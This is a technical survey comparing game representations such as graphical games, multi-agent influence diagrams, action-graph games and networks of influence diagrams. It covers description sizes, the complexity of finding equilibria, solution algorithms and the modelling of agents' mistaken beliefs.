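Graphical games, MAIDs, action-graph games and game networks can all describe any game in which everyone moves once, at the same time, but the descriptions can be large. If twenty players have two actions each and their payoffs follow no pattern, a graphical game, a MAID and an action-graph game each need 20,971,520 payoffs, as many as the normal form.

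So showing that a formalism can represent a game means little. A stronger claim is that the description stays small, growing only polynomially with the number of players. Even a small description may capture the game's pattern in its tables rather than its graph. For example, a MAID can describe the lane game in a few thousand numbers if the modeller adds extra nodes, but the graph doesn't show that those nodes count cars.

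### Which games does each formalism cover?

Among the notations for simultaneous moves, Bayesian action-graph games cover private information, and Jiang and Leyton-Brown say they can represent any Bayesian game. These notations can represent a game with several stages only if each complete plan for playing it is treated as a single action. Jiang and colleagues consider this conversion mainly of theoretical interest because it tends to make the game vastly larger.

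MAIDs and temporal action-graph games (TAGGs) describe stages directly. In their paper on temporal games, Jiang and colleagues say that both cover every game with perfect recall. Both formalisms also cover games with imperfect recall if no information set includes points from different time steps. Each node in a network of influence diagrams is a MAID, so it has the same limits.

This condition excludes *absentmindedness*, which *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes as being unable to recall whether one has been in the same situation before. The standard example, from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, is a driver who passes two identical exits. Taking the first is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. At either exit, she can't remember whether she has already passed one, so she has to continue with the same probability $p$ at both. Her expected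 payoff is $4p(1-p) + p^2$, which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at $p = 2/3$.

The normal form of this game has only two pure strategies, "always exit" and "always continue". They yield payoffs of 0 and 1, so no mixture of them reaches 4/3. Treating plans as actions therefore changes this game, although it preserves the equilibria of games with perfect recall.

Later papers represent the driver in a MAID in two ways. Hammond and colleagues use one decision node for her strategy and a chance node for what happens at each exit. The decision node's value must then be a probability, because a choice between "exit" and "continue" would make her do the same thing at both exits. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* keeps two ordinary decision nodes and attaches the same decision rule to both, with a separate random draw at each exit. Two decisions can share a rule only if they have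 the same options and the same possible observations.

An agent who only forgets what she saw or did is easier to represent, since the modeller just leaves out an information edge. But the game may then have no Nash equilibrium if agents randomise independently at each decision. In an example from the same paper, Alice and Bob play matching pennies, in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they don't. Bob has to submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, by which time he has forgotten it. He loses if his two choices disagree. He needs to be unpredictable to Alice, but if he randomises independently each time, his choices will often disagree.

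### Twenty players in a ring

Suppose twenty players sit in a circle. Each has two actions, and a player's payoff depends on their own action and those of the players on either side. Three quite different graphs describe this game with the same number of payoffs:

| | Nodes | Edges or arrows | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical game | 20 players | 20 | 20 × 8 = 160 |
| MAID | 20 decisions, 20 utility nodes | 60 | 20 × 8 = 160 |
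| Action-graph game | 40 actions | 160 | 40 × 4 = 160 |

In the graphical game, each local matrix covers three players with two actions each, so it has eight entries. In the MAID, nobody observes anything, so no arrows lead into the decisions. Each player's utility node has three parents, so its table also has eight rows.

The action graph has two private nodes for each player. Each node has arrows from the four nodes that belong to the player's two neighbours. The neighbours can choose their nodes in four combinations, so each node needs four payoffs. The general size formula for action graphs gives an upper bound of 354,200 payoffs here, because it covers the case where every player can choose every node.

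Bhat and Leyton-Brown show that the same construction turns any graphical game into an equally compact action-graph game. Some action-graph games, such as the lane game, can't be written as equally compact graphical games. Thompson and Leyton-Brown call action graphs strictly more powerful than graphical games.

A MAID can also be more compact than a graphical game because it can split a payoff into a sum of utility nodes. In the door game, for example, Ben could have a separate utility node for each neighbour. This would save no space in the ring, since two tables of four rows are as large as one table of eight.

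### A message about hidden bits

The formalisms differ much more on games with private information. Suppose nature draws $k$ independent bits. A sender sees all of them and sends a one-bit message. A receiver sees only the message and picks one of two acts. The sender's payoff depends only on the act, and the receiver's depends on the act and the first bit.

The MAID needs one probability for each of the $k$ bits, two payoffs for the sender and four for the receiver. That is $k + 6$ numbers, or nine with three bits.

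In the normal form, a pure strategy for the sender specifies a message for each of the eight combinations of bits, so she has $2^8 = 256$ strategies. The receiver has four. The table therefore has 256 × 4 = 1,024 cells with two payoffs each, or 2,048 payoffs. A graphical game has two nodes joined by an edge and the same 2,048 payoffs. The game tree has 32 leaves, which hold 64 payoffs, and needs seven probabilities for the bits.

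With ten bits, the MAID needs 16 numbers and the tree needs 9,215. The normal form needs about 1.4 × 10³⁰⁹.

The sender's decision rule doesn't shrink in the same way. With ten bits it still has 1,024 rows, because she observes all ten. However, the MAID shows, as the two-node graphical game does not, that she can do just as well without observing them. Once her message is known, no open path leads from any bit to her payoff, so all her observations pass Milch and Koller's test for ignorable information.

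We can try to make the graphical game smaller by turning each information set into a separate player. This doesn't change the equilibria here, because the sender and receiver each move at most once in any play of the game. With three bits, eight players replace the sender and two replace the receiver. If each new player receives the original player's expected payoff, that payoff depends on all ten actions. The game then needs 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 payoffs, five times as many as before.

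We can reduce this by ignoring the cases that a player can't affect. Each sender-player then considers only its own combination of bits, so its payoff depends on its message and on what the two receiver-players would do, which takes eight entries. Each receiver-player considers only the cases where its message arrives, but its payoff still depends on which of the eight sender-players would send that message, so its matrix has $2^9 = 512$ entries. The total is 8 × 8 + 2 × 512 = 1,088 payoffs, about half the size of the normal form. With ten bits, each receiver-player has 1,024 neighbours, so the game is still far too large to write down.

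An action graph is more compact because a receiver-player's payoff is a sum over the combinations of bits. If each arrow has a weight, 64 weights are enough for three bits and 8,192 for ten, the same as the numbers of payoffs in the trees. Splitting up the players can't reduce the game to the size of the MAID, because the number of information sets grows exponentially with $k$.

### From a diagram to a tree and back

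To turn a MAID into a tree, Hammond and colleagues order its variables so that parents come before children, then split the tree on each variable in turn. The probabilities at a chance node come from the MAID's tables. Two nodes for the same decision belong to the same information set if the decision's parents have the same values at both. Each player's payoff at a leaf is the sum of the values of that player's utility nodes.

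In the signalling game with three bits, the tree has 16 points where the receiver moves, in two information sets of eight. The MAID has one node for the receiver, with one arrow into it. If we only want to find equilibria, the tree doesn't need to split on chance events that nobody observes. That doesn't make this tree smaller, because the sender observes every bit.

Converting a tree to a diagram requires some judgement. In Hammond and colleagues' taxi game, the second taxi sees which hotel the first one chose, so the tree has two points where the second taxi moves. We could represent these as two decision nodes, but it makes more sense to merge them into one with an information edge. In general, a tree doesn't show whether two branching points represent the same real-world event, so the modeller has to supply that knowledge to get the more compact diagram.

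The resulting diagram can also be larger than the tree. Every decision in a MAID occurs in every play of the game, so its tables include combinations that could never arise in the tree. Hammond and colleagues assign zero payoffs to these combinations. For a centipede game with 20 possible moves, the tree has 21 leaves and 42 payoffs. A simple MAID gives each player one utility node with all 20 decisions as parents, so the tables contain 2,097,152 payoffs.

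According to Hammond and colleagues, the MAID never needs more space than the game tree if the modeller stores the tables as small trees, as Crowley proposes. The pattern then appears in the stored trees but not in the diagram.

We can represent it in the diagram by adding variables that record whether the game is still running. The variable after each move depends only on the previous one and the current decision, so its table has at most four rows. Each player also gets a utility node for each move, which depends on whether the game was still running and whether the current player ended it. With 20 moves, the diagram needs 230 entries, which is more than the tree's 42, but each additional move adds only 12.

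### Counting cars inside a MAID

Extra variables can also make a MAID of the lane game much smaller than the direct version, with its 69.7 billion payoffs. In general, if every variable has two values, the size of a MAID is

$$\sum_{V} 2^{|\mathrm{Pa}(V)|}$$

where $V$ runs over the chance and utility nodes. With three lanes, the decisions have three values, so each parent triples the number of rows. A MAID is compact only if all its chance and utility nodes have few parents.

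A natural first step is to add a node for each lane to count the cars in it, as Jiang and colleagues do in their basic translation from TAGGs to MAIDs. The payoffs then depend on the counts, but each counting node still has 20 parents, so its table has $3^{20}$ rows. The three counting tables alone have about 10.5 billion entries.

The size falls much further if we use the chains of additions that Jiang and colleagues introduced for computing expected payoffs. Each lane gets a chain of 20 nodes. The first records whether driver 1 chose the lane, and each later node adds 1 to the previous total if the next driver chose it. The $i$th node needs $3i$ rows, because the driver has three possible decisions and the previous total has $i$ possible values. A chain therefore has 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 630 rows, and the three chains together have 1,890. Each row contains one number, the new total, because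 nothing here is random.

The payoffs need a similar change. If a driver's utility node had her decision and all three final counts as parents, its table would have 3 × 21³ = 27,783 rows, or 555,660 for all the drivers. Jiang and colleagues split such a payoff into a sum of one term per action. The term for the left lane depends only on the driver's decision and the final count for that lane, so its table has 3 × 21 = 63 rows. The term is zero if she chose a different lane. With three terms each, the tables for all twenty drivers have 3,780 rows, which brings the whole MAID to 5,670 entries.

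For $n$ drivers, the total is $13.5\,n(n+1)$. With 40 drivers it is 22,140, compared with about 4.9 × 10²⁰ payoffs for the direct MAID and 120 for the action graph. The MAID is larger than the action graph because each driver has separate payoff tables, even though all the drivers have the same preferences.

Counting variables can also be necessary to describe what players know. An information edge from a player's decision reveals exactly what that player chose. In the tollbooth game with four waves, drivers see how many cars are in each lane but not which car went where, so their information edges must come from counting nodes. The same chains work for this version, with 1,890 rows. The payoff tables have 2,430 rows because drivers in the early waves can share a lane with fewer cars. The MAID needs 4,320 entries in total, compared with 150 payoffs in the TAGG.

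These examples fit the general results of Jiang and colleagues. Any MAID can become a TAGG of the same size. One way is to give each decision its own action nodes, keep the chance variables, and replace each utility node with a dummy decision that has only one option. The payoff for that option has the same parents as the old utility node, so the tables don't grow, and the signalling game still needs $k + 6$ numbers.

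The basic translation from a TAGG to a MAID can make the game exponentially larger because each counting node depends on so many decisions. Replacing each counting node with a chain of nodes keeps the MAID's size polynomial in the size of the TAGG. So neither formalism has an exponential advantage over the other if the modeller is free to add variables. The difference is still large in practice, because a modeller can write down the lane game's three-node action graph directly but has to think of the counting chains before the MAID becomes compact.

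The chains also don't make the pattern obvious. The MAID for the lane game has 140 nodes, and a reader can see that other drivers affect a driver's payoff only through three final nodes. But the arrows would look the same if those nodes recorded the last driver to choose each lane instead of the number of drivers in it. The chains also put the drivers in an order, although the drivers all move at once and any order would work.

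### The sizes side by side

Each size in the table below is the total number of payoffs, probabilities and entries in the tables for added variables. Where a MAID has two sizes, the second is for the version that uses the extra variables described above. The last column lists patterns that a reader can see in the graph or tree without looking at the numbers.

| Game | Normal form | Tree | Graphical game | MAID | AGG or TAGG | What stays visible |
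|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 players, two actions, no pattern | 20,971,520 | 20,971,520 | 20,971,520 | 20,971,520 | 20,971,520 | There is no pattern to show |
| Ring of 20 players | 20,971,520 | 20,971,520 | 160 | 160 | 160 | Who affects whom, in all three graphs |
| Signalling with three bits | 2,048 | 71 | 2,048 | 9 | 9 | Who observes what and which bit matters, in the MAID |
| Centipede with six moves | 128 | 14 | 128 | 128 or 62 | 62 | Where the game can end, in the tree |
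| Lane game, 20 drivers | 69.7 billion | 69.7 billion | 69.7 billion | 69.7 billion or 5,670 | 60 | That drivers in different lanes don't affect each other, in the action graph |
| Tollbooth, four waves of five | Over 10⁵³⁵ | 69.7 billion | Over 10⁵³⁵ | 17.5 billion or 4,320 | 150 | Which lanes matter, in the action graph; what each driver sees, in the MAID with counting nodes |

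## How hard is it to find an equilibrium in each formalism?

The equilibria of a game can be hard to find even when its description is small. Suppose a hundred players have two actions each, and each player's payoff depends on their own action and those of three others. A graphical game describes this with 1,600 payoffs, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations of actions, and no known method quickly finds a Nash equilibrium of every such game.

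Checking every combination of actions for a pure equilibrium counts as easy in the normal form, because the input table already lists them all. A graphical game's input is exponentially shorter, so a method that counts as easy there would have to find a pure equilibrium, or show that none exists, after checking only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

### NP-complete and PPAD-complete problems

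Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the input. The class *NP* contains yes-or-no questions for which a program can quickly confirm a "yes" given the right evidence. Whether a graphical game has a pure equilibrium is one such question, because a program can quickly check a proposed list of actions. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if a program can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one despite decades of searching.

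Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello proved in 2005 that deciding whether a graphical game has a pure Nash equilibrium is NP-complete, even if no player has more than three neighbours. They also found fast algorithms for games in which each player has few neighbours and the graph is close to a tree.

*On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (Daskalakis, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2008) shows why a pure equilibrium can be hard to find by turning a logical circuit into a game. Deciding whether any setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true is a standard NP-complete problem. In the game, each gate becomes a player who does best by choosing the value that the gate should produce. Two extra players can settle on pure strategies only if the output is true, so finding a pure equilibrium means finding inputs that make the output true.

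If players may use mixed strategies, an equilibrium always exists, so the hard part is finding one. Christos Papadimitriou defined the class *PPAD* in 1994 for problems of this kind. In the standard example, a huge collection of points is joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate paths and loops. You know one point where a path starts, and you have to find another point where a path starts or ends. There must be one, because every path in a finite collection has two ends. But if each point's name has a hundred binary digits, there may be 10³⁰ points, and you have only a short program that gives the neighbours of any point you name. You could follow the path from its start, but it might pass through most of the points.

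A problem in PPAD is *PPAD-complete* if every other problem in the class can be translated into it. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in a two-player game written as an ordinary payoff table. Ortiz credits Chen and Deng with proving the two-player result in 2005, and notes that the series of proofs leading to it used graphical games as intermediate steps. Most researchers doubt that PPAD-complete problems can be solved quickly, but nobody has proved that they can't.

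Nash and Lloyd Shapley built a poker-like game for three players whose only equilibrium uses irrational probabilities, although all its payoffs are rational. A program can't write such numbers out in full, so the results for three or more players concern approximate equilibria with a very small error.

*A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* proves that deciding whether a graphical game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, even with two actions per player and at most four neighbours each. The problem is also NP-hard for MAIDs, because any graphical game is easy to write as one.

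### Computing one expected payoff

Checking whether given mixed strategies form an equilibrium requires computing the players' expected payoffs. The time this computation takes largely determines how a compact formalism compares with the normal form.

Daskalakis, Fabrikant and Papadimitriou showed in 2006 that finding an equilibrium of a compactly represented game is no harder than finding one in the normal form, provided that a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications gives the expected payoffs. A program can translate the compact game into a two-player table of polynomial size and turn an equilibrium of that table into one of the original game. Daskalakis and colleagues use this result to show that action-graph games belong to PPAD.

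| Formalism | How to compute an expected payoff | Time relative to the description |
|---|---|---|
| Normal form | Sum over all combinations of actions | Polynomial |
| Graphical game | Sum over the neighbours' actions | Polynomial |
| Action-graph game | Add the players to the counts one at a time | Polynomial |
| MAID or game network | Calculate probabilities in a Bayesian network | Exponential in the treewidth with standard methods |

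A MAID can be hard to solve even if it has only one decision. Suppose thirty coin tosses are the inputs to a logical circuit, and each gate is a chance node with two parents. An agent can pay a stake of 2⁻³¹ to win 1 if the circuit's output is true. If at least one of the 2³⁰ combinations of tosses makes the output true, the chance of winning is at least 2⁻³⁰, so the agent should bet. Otherwise it should not. No table in the diagram has more than four rows, but to choose correctly the agent must determine whether any combination makes the output true. The same construction works for any number of tosses.

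### Correlated equilibria are easier

A correlated equilibrium, in which a trusted party recommends an action to each player, is easier to find than a Nash equilibrium. If $P(a)$ is the probability of drawing the combination of actions $a$, nobody gains by disobeying as long as

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} P(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \ge 0$$

for every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$. Here $a_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's actions.

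Ann and Raj, who want to meet at the beach or the cinema, could let a coin toss decide for both of them. If the toss selects the beach, Raj knows that Ann is going there, so he gets 2 by going too and 1 by going to the cinema. With the coin toss, each expects an average payoff of 2.5. In the Nash equilibrium where they randomise separately, each expects only about 1.67 because they often miss each other.

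All these conditions are linear in $P$, so finding a correlated equilibrium is a linear programming problem, for which fast methods exist. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomise independently, and that condition isn't linear. Size is still an obstacle to finding a correlated equilibrium, since a game with twenty players and two actions each has only 40 inequalities but 1,048,576 unknown probabilities.

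In 2008 Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found a way around this. They work with the linear program's *dual*, in which unknowns and conditions swap roles, so it has 40 unknowns and over a million conditions. Their method generates only the conditions it needs, finding each one by computing expected payoffs. Numerical errors could prevent the original version from producing an exact equilibrium. Jiang and Leyton-Brown fixed this in 2011, and their version returns a lottery over a polynomial number of combinations.

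Graphical games and action-graph games therefore have fast methods for finding correlated equilibria, although their Nash equilibria are hard to find. The method doesn't apply to MAIDs in general. Expected payoffs in a MAID can be hard to compute, and the method also requires a list of each player's pure strategies. In the signalling game, the sender who sees ten bits has 2¹⁰²⁴ pure strategies.

### Graphical games

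In graphical games where every player has two actions and at most two neighbours, Elkind and colleagues' algorithm finds exact equilibria in polynomial time. Allowing a third neighbour makes the problem PPAD-complete, even for an approximate equilibrium whose error shrinks only polynomially as the number of players grows.

Elkind and colleagues also proved that finding exact equilibria is PPAD-complete even for two-action games of degree three with constant *pathwidth*. Pathwidth measures how far a graph is from being a path and is never smaller than treewidth, so a low treewidth doesn't make exact equilibria easy to find. Deligkas and colleagues showed that in polymatrix games with enough actions per player, the problem is hard even when the graph is a path.

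Low treewidth helps more if a fixed error is acceptable. If each player has few neighbours, an approximate equilibrium can be found in polynomial time even if treewidth grows logarithmically with the number of players. Grid methods such as TreeNash, which need a number of grid points proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, suggest why accuracy matters so much. Each extra decimal place multiplies the grid by ten, so two places may be feasible but a hundred are not.

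On graphs without a treewidth limit, even a crude approximate equilibrium is hard to find. Suppose every player in a two-action graphical game with payoffs between 0 and 1 tosses a fair coin. Each player then chooses a best response at least half the time, so nobody can gain more than 1/2 by switching strategies. *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) proves that guaranteeing any constant bound below 1/2 on that gain is PPAD-complete.

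They obtain a similar result for *well-supported* equilibria, in which every action that a player sometimes uses must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. If at most $d$ other players affect each player's payoff, the problem becomes hard for $\varepsilon$ below $1 - 2/(2^d+1)$:

| Players who affect each payoff, at most | Smallest error that a fast method can guarantee, unless PPAD is easy |
|---|---|
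| 2 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.778 |
| 5 | 0.939 |
| 10 | 0.998 |

A simple algorithm reaches each of these limits. If some action is within $\varepsilon$ of a player's best whatever the others do, the algorithm fixes that player's choice and simplifies the game. When no such players are left, each remaining player chooses an action by tossing a coin. With $d = 2$, a remaining player faces at most four combinations of the others' actions. One action can be better by up to 1 in three of them, but it must be worse by more than $\varepsilon = 0.6$ in at least one. Its average advantage is therefore at most (3 − 0.6)/4 = 0.6.

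The hardness proof turns a different kind of circuit into a game. The circuit may contain loops, and each wire can be 0, 1 or undecided. Each wire becomes a player who plays one action if the wire is 0, plays the other if it is 1, and mixes the two if it is undecided. For example, the player for a NOT gate's output wire earns 1 for playing the opposite of the input wire's player and 0 otherwise. The circuit also has a gate with two outputs, at least one of which must be 0 or 1. Without this gate, leaving every wire undecided would be an easy solution.

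These worst-case results concern finding strategies that are best responses for every player. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, October 2026) relaxes that requirement for games with a fixed number of actions in which at most two other players affect each player's payoff. In very large games of this kind, its polynomial-time algorithm gives nearly three quarters of the players a best response to within any fixed error. In polymatrix games, these players' best responses are exact.

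The algorithm first picks some players and fixes their actions arbitrarily. It picks these players so that the others fall into small groups, which it can solve one after another because later groups don't affect earlier ones. The guarantee approaches three quarters very slowly. For a million players who each depend on two others, the published formula gives only 55%.

For two-action polymatrix games, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos also lower the error that a fast algorithm can guarantee for all players from 0.2 to 0.191. The problem is PPAD-hard for errors below about 0.088, and its difficulty between these values remains open. The two researchers also discuss a 2016 conjecture that even approximately satisfying almost all the gates in circuits related to these games is PPAD-hard. They report in a footnote that a manuscript generated with an OpenAI model contains a claimed proof of a version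 of this conjecture, but they know of no independent verification.

### Action-graph games

In the lane game, all drivers can choose from the same three lanes. Daskalakis and colleagues group players with the same available actions into a *type*. They give a fast approximation method for action-graph games with a fixed number of types, fixed treewidth and a fixed limit on each node's neighbours. The lane game qualifies because it has one type and no arrows between different lanes.

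The method relies on a fact about symmetry: there is always an equilibrium in which all players of the same type use the same mixed strategy. With one type, the program needs only one probability for each action instead of one for each action and player. If the action graph is a tree, it proceeds as follows:

1. Restrict the probabilities to multiples of a small step.
2. Guess the expected payoff $v$ that every action in use should give.
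3. Work from the leaves of the tree to the root, recording which probabilities for neighbouring actions are compatible with $v$. Actions in use must pay about $v$, and unused actions must not pay noticeably more.
4. Keep track of the total probability assigned so far, which must equal 1 at the root.
5. If no solution exists for this $v$, try the next value.

Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for action graphs of treewidth 1 if the number of types isn't limited, and even with one type if the treewidth isn't limited. In both cases, deciding whether there is a pure equilibrium is NP-complete.

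The proof for treewidth 1 shows that a game can be hard even when its action graph is simple. Daskalakis and colleagues start with a hard graphical game, give each player several copies, and divide the player's connections among them to break up the graph. An auxiliary player bets on whether the original or a copy is more likely to choose a certain action. The copy gains from choosing that action if the bet is on the original, and loses if the bet is on the copy. In equilibrium, the copy therefore chooses the action with the same probability as the original.

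No path in the action graph connects the original's actions to the copy's. The auxiliary player links them by owning one action on each side, but action graphs have no edges for ownership. A graph can therefore consist of small, simple pieces even when the players depend on one another in complicated ways.

The proof for one type uses a large number of identical players. Each player in the original graphical game becomes a pair of actions, and whichever action in the pair more of the identical players choose counts as the original player's choice. Players get a bonus for choosing from pairs that few others choose, which ensures that every pair is used.

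### Components and treewidth in MAIDs

Koller and Milch's algorithm saves time when the relevance graph splits into small components, but not on the games that graphical games describe best.

Any graphical game can be written as a MAID, as the ring of twenty players was, with one decision node and one utility node per player. If Ben's action affects Ada's payoff, there is an open path from the dummy parent of Ben's decision to Ada's utility node, so her decision relies on his. If her action also affects his payoff, his decision relies on hers. When all influence is mutual, each edge of the graphical game becomes two arrows in the relevance graph, one in each direction, so if the graph is connected, all the decisions belong to one component.

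For the ring of twenty players, Koller and Milch's algorithm would therefore build a tree with 1,048,576 leaves, although the MAID has only 160 payoffs. But the MAID's treewidth is 4 and stays at 4 as more players join the ring, so calculating probabilities in the diagram never takes a table with more than 32 entries.

The bet on the circuit is the opposite case. It has one decision, so there is nothing left to decompose, but the treewidth can be very high. Small components and low treewidth are different kinds of structure, and a game can have either, both or neither:

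| Game | Decisions in the largest component | Treewidth of the MAID |
|---|---|---|
| Original Road example, 34 owners | 2 | Low, however long the road |
| Ring of 20 players | 20 | 4 |
| Bet on a large circuit | 1 | Can be very high |
| 30-by-30 grid of players | 900 | At least 30 |

Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos's algorithm applies the component idea to graphical games. It fixes some players' actions without trying to satisfy those players, which leaves small groups that it solves in order. These groups are the components that a relevance graph would show after removing the players with fixed actions.

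### Following a path to an equilibrium

Blum, Shelton and Koller's continuation method doesn't need small components. It adapts a method that Govindan and Wilson developed for tables and trees, and the tram game shows how it works. Give the passenger a bonus of 10 for buying a ticket and the company a bonus of 10 for not inspecting. With bonuses this large, each player has an obvious best action whatever the other does. Then reduce both bonuses to a fraction $\lambda$ of their original size and adjust the strategies so that they remain in equilibrium:

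| $\lambda$ | Probability of buying | Probability of inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 down to 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Falls from 1 to 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

At $\lambda = 0.2$ the passenger no longer prefers to buy, so the probability of buying falls until inspecting becomes worthwhile. Both probabilities then rise as the bonuses disappear, and the path ends at the equilibrium of the original game. In larger games the path can turn back, so that $\lambda$ rises for a while. If $\lambda$ passes through zero several times, the path yields several equilibria.

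At each step, the program computes how every expected payoff changes when any player's strategy changes slightly. This calculation takes most of the time, and Blum and colleagues use the game's structure to speed it up. In a graphical game, the calculation for each player involves only that player's neighbours, so the time for a step is exponential in the size of the largest neighbourhood but doesn't depend on the treewidth. In a MAID, the program computes joint probabilities by passing tables between overlapping groups of variables, and the size of the largest table depends on the treewidth. Bhat and Leyton-Brown's statement that the method is exponential in the treewidth therefore applies only to the MAID version.

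There is no general limit on the number of steps, so the method doesn't contradict the hardness results.

Blum and colleagues tested the graphical-game version on roads, rings and square grids with three actions per player. It handled games with up to 45 players. A ring of that size needs 1,215 payoffs, while its normal form would need about 1.3 × 10²³. The error never exceeded 10⁻¹². They compared it with Vickrey and Koller's approximate method, which had average errors of about 0.01 on roads and grids with random payoffs and 0.03 on rings.

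On rings, the continuation method was faster than Vickrey and Koller's method up to 20 or 30 players and slower after that. On grids, where treewidth grows with the size of the grid, the continuation method was much faster. Its time per step grew with the cube of the number of players. Starting from a simpler approximation of the game left so little work that the continuation itself finished within a second, although finding the starting point took longer.

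The method sometimes lost the path because of numerical errors and had to start again. This happened in 29% of the graphical games, which needed an average of 2.2 restarts. The largest games sometimes needed eight or nine.

For MAIDs, Blum and colleagues chose games that form a single component. They solved chains of up to 21 agents and the game in which landowners plan, spy on a neighbour and then build, with up to nine owners. The nine-owner version has 26 chance and decision nodes with two values each, so its tree has about 67 million leaves. They could run Gambit and the tree version of the continuation method only on smaller games. Only two of the chain games needed a restart. The equilibria in these tests differ slightly from ordinary ones, because the method requires every sequence of an agent's actions to have a probability of at least 10⁻⁴.

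The two MAID algorithms can work together. Decomposition splits the game into components, and continuation solves each one. Blum and colleagues recommend this combination because their continuation method doesn't automatically achieve the savings that decomposition offers. They also note that nobody had implemented La Mura's methods for game networks, and that some questions about paths that fail to converge seemed unresolved.

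### Software

PyCID, the open-source library behind Hammond and colleagues' 2021 paper, solves MAIDs by decomposition, much like Koller and Milch's algorithm. It solves components with one decision itself and passes those with several to Gambit as game trees.

The tree grows exponentially with the number of decisions and observed variables in the component. This approach can solve the Tree Killer game without Gambit, and it can solve the hiring game using one small tree. It can also handle a long road if the components remain pairs of owners, but not the 34-owner version with shared bedrock, which forms a single component.

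## How do networks of influence diagrams represent agents who are wrong about each other?

The Nash equilibria that PyCID computes predict behaviour well only if the players understand the game and expect each other to play sensibly. A baseball manager may instead expect his rival to follow bad advice, or know that he himself tends to give in to pressure. A MAID has no obvious way to represent such beliefs, because its nodes describe a single situation that all the players understand in the same way.

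In a *network of influence diagrams* (NID), Gal and Pfeffer use a separate MAID for each way an agent might see the game, and record each agent's beliefs about which agent is using which MAID. They had in mind online auctions and other systems where people deal with computer agents designed by different organisations, so nobody can be sure how the others make decisions.

### Bad advice from an expert

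Alice again decides whether her runner should steal a base, and Bob decides at the same moment whether to call a pitch-out. Gal and Pfeffer's printed payoffs make stealing a mistake for Alice whatever Bob does, so the mixed equilibrium they report doesn't follow from them. A simpler game shows the same idea. These are Alice's payoffs, and Bob gets the opposite:

| | Bob pitches out | Bob doesn't pitch out |
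|---|---|---|
| Alice steals | −2 | 1 |
| Alice stays | 1 | 0 |

If Alice and Bob each know that the other will choose well, Alice steals with probability 1/4 and Bob pitches out with probability 1/4. Both of Alice's actions then have an expected payoff of 1/4 for her, and both of Bob's have an expected payoff of −1/4 for him.

Now suppose experts publicly advise Alice to steal and Bob to pitch out. Each manager thinks the other will follow this advice with probability 0.7 and otherwise choose a best response, but neither intends to follow it.

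Bob expects Alice to steal with probability at least 0.7, whatever she would do on her own. A pitch-out is then worth at least 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 to him, and not pitching out is worth at most −0.7, so he pitches out. Alice expects a pitch-out with probability at least 0.7. Stealing is therefore worth at most −1.1 to her and staying is worth at least 0.7, so she stays.

Alice therefore wins 1 from Bob. This isn't an equilibrium of the ordinary game, because Bob would do better not to pitch out when the runner stays put. Both managers also expect to come out ahead, which can't happen in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. Bob expects 1.1, and Alice expects 1 because she can work out that Bob will pitch out with or without the advice.

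The managers would do the same with less suspicion, as long as each thinks the other will follow the advice with probability above 1/4. If that probability is 0.1, Alice steals with probability 1/6 and Bob pitches out with probability 1/6. Bob then expects a steal with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 1/4, which leaves him indifferent between pitching out and not. Alice is likewise indifferent about stealing.

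### Blocks and Mod nodes

A NID is a directed graph in which each node is a MAID. Gal and Pfeffer call these nodes *blocks* to distinguish them from the nodes inside each MAID. The baseball game has three blocks. The top-level block contains the game, with a decision for each manager. Blocks S and P each contain a single chance node. In block S, Alice steals for certain, and in block P, Bob pitches out for certain.

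*Mod nodes* connect the blocks. The node Mod[Bob, Steal] gives the probabilities that Bob assigns to the different blocks that Alice may be using to decide whether to steal. Every agent who makes a decision in a block has a Mod node there for each of the block's decisions, including its own:

| Node in the top-level block | Top-level | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mod[Bob, Steal] | 0.3 | 0.7 | – |
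| Mod[Alice, PitchOut] | 0.3 | – | 0.7 |
| Mod[Alice, Steal] | 1 | – | – |
| Mod[Bob, PitchOut] | 1 | – | – |

The last two rows mean that each manager is sure of making their own decision by thinking about the real game.

A Mod node can point to a block only if the decision appears there as either a decision node or a chance node. If it is a decision node, the agent analyses that block to decide what to do. If it is a chance node, as in S and P, the agent follows a fixed pattern of behaviour, like an automaton. In the graph of blocks, an arrow from the top-level block to S labelled {Bob, Steal} shows that Bob considers S possible.

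A Mod node is a chance node, so other variables can influence it. Gal and Pfeffer use this to represent collusion. In their example, Alice, Bob and Carol are electing one of themselves to chair a committee, and Alice, the current chair, keeps the job if there is a draw. Being chair is worth 2 to her, and if she loses, having voted for the winner is worth 1. She thinks there is a 0.5 probability that her rivals have agreed to back Carol, a 0.3 probability that they have agreed to back Bob, and a 0.2 probability that they have no agreement. Whoever has promised to support the other breaks the promise with probability 0.1.

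A chance node for the agreement has arrows to both of Alice's Mod nodes, so her expectations about Bob's vote and Carol's vote change together. If Bob and Carol vote for themselves when they have no agreement, a vote for Carol is worth 0.73 to Alice, a vote for herself 0.56, and a vote for Bob 0.55.

### Turning the network into one MAID

To solve a NID, Gal and Pfeffer convert it into a single MAID:

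1. Copy the nodes of every block. A chance or utility node that comes after a decision gets one copy for each agent, because agents who expect different actions also expect different consequences. Earlier nodes get one copy for everybody.
2. Copy the arrows and tables too, so that each agent's copies depend on one another as the original nodes did.
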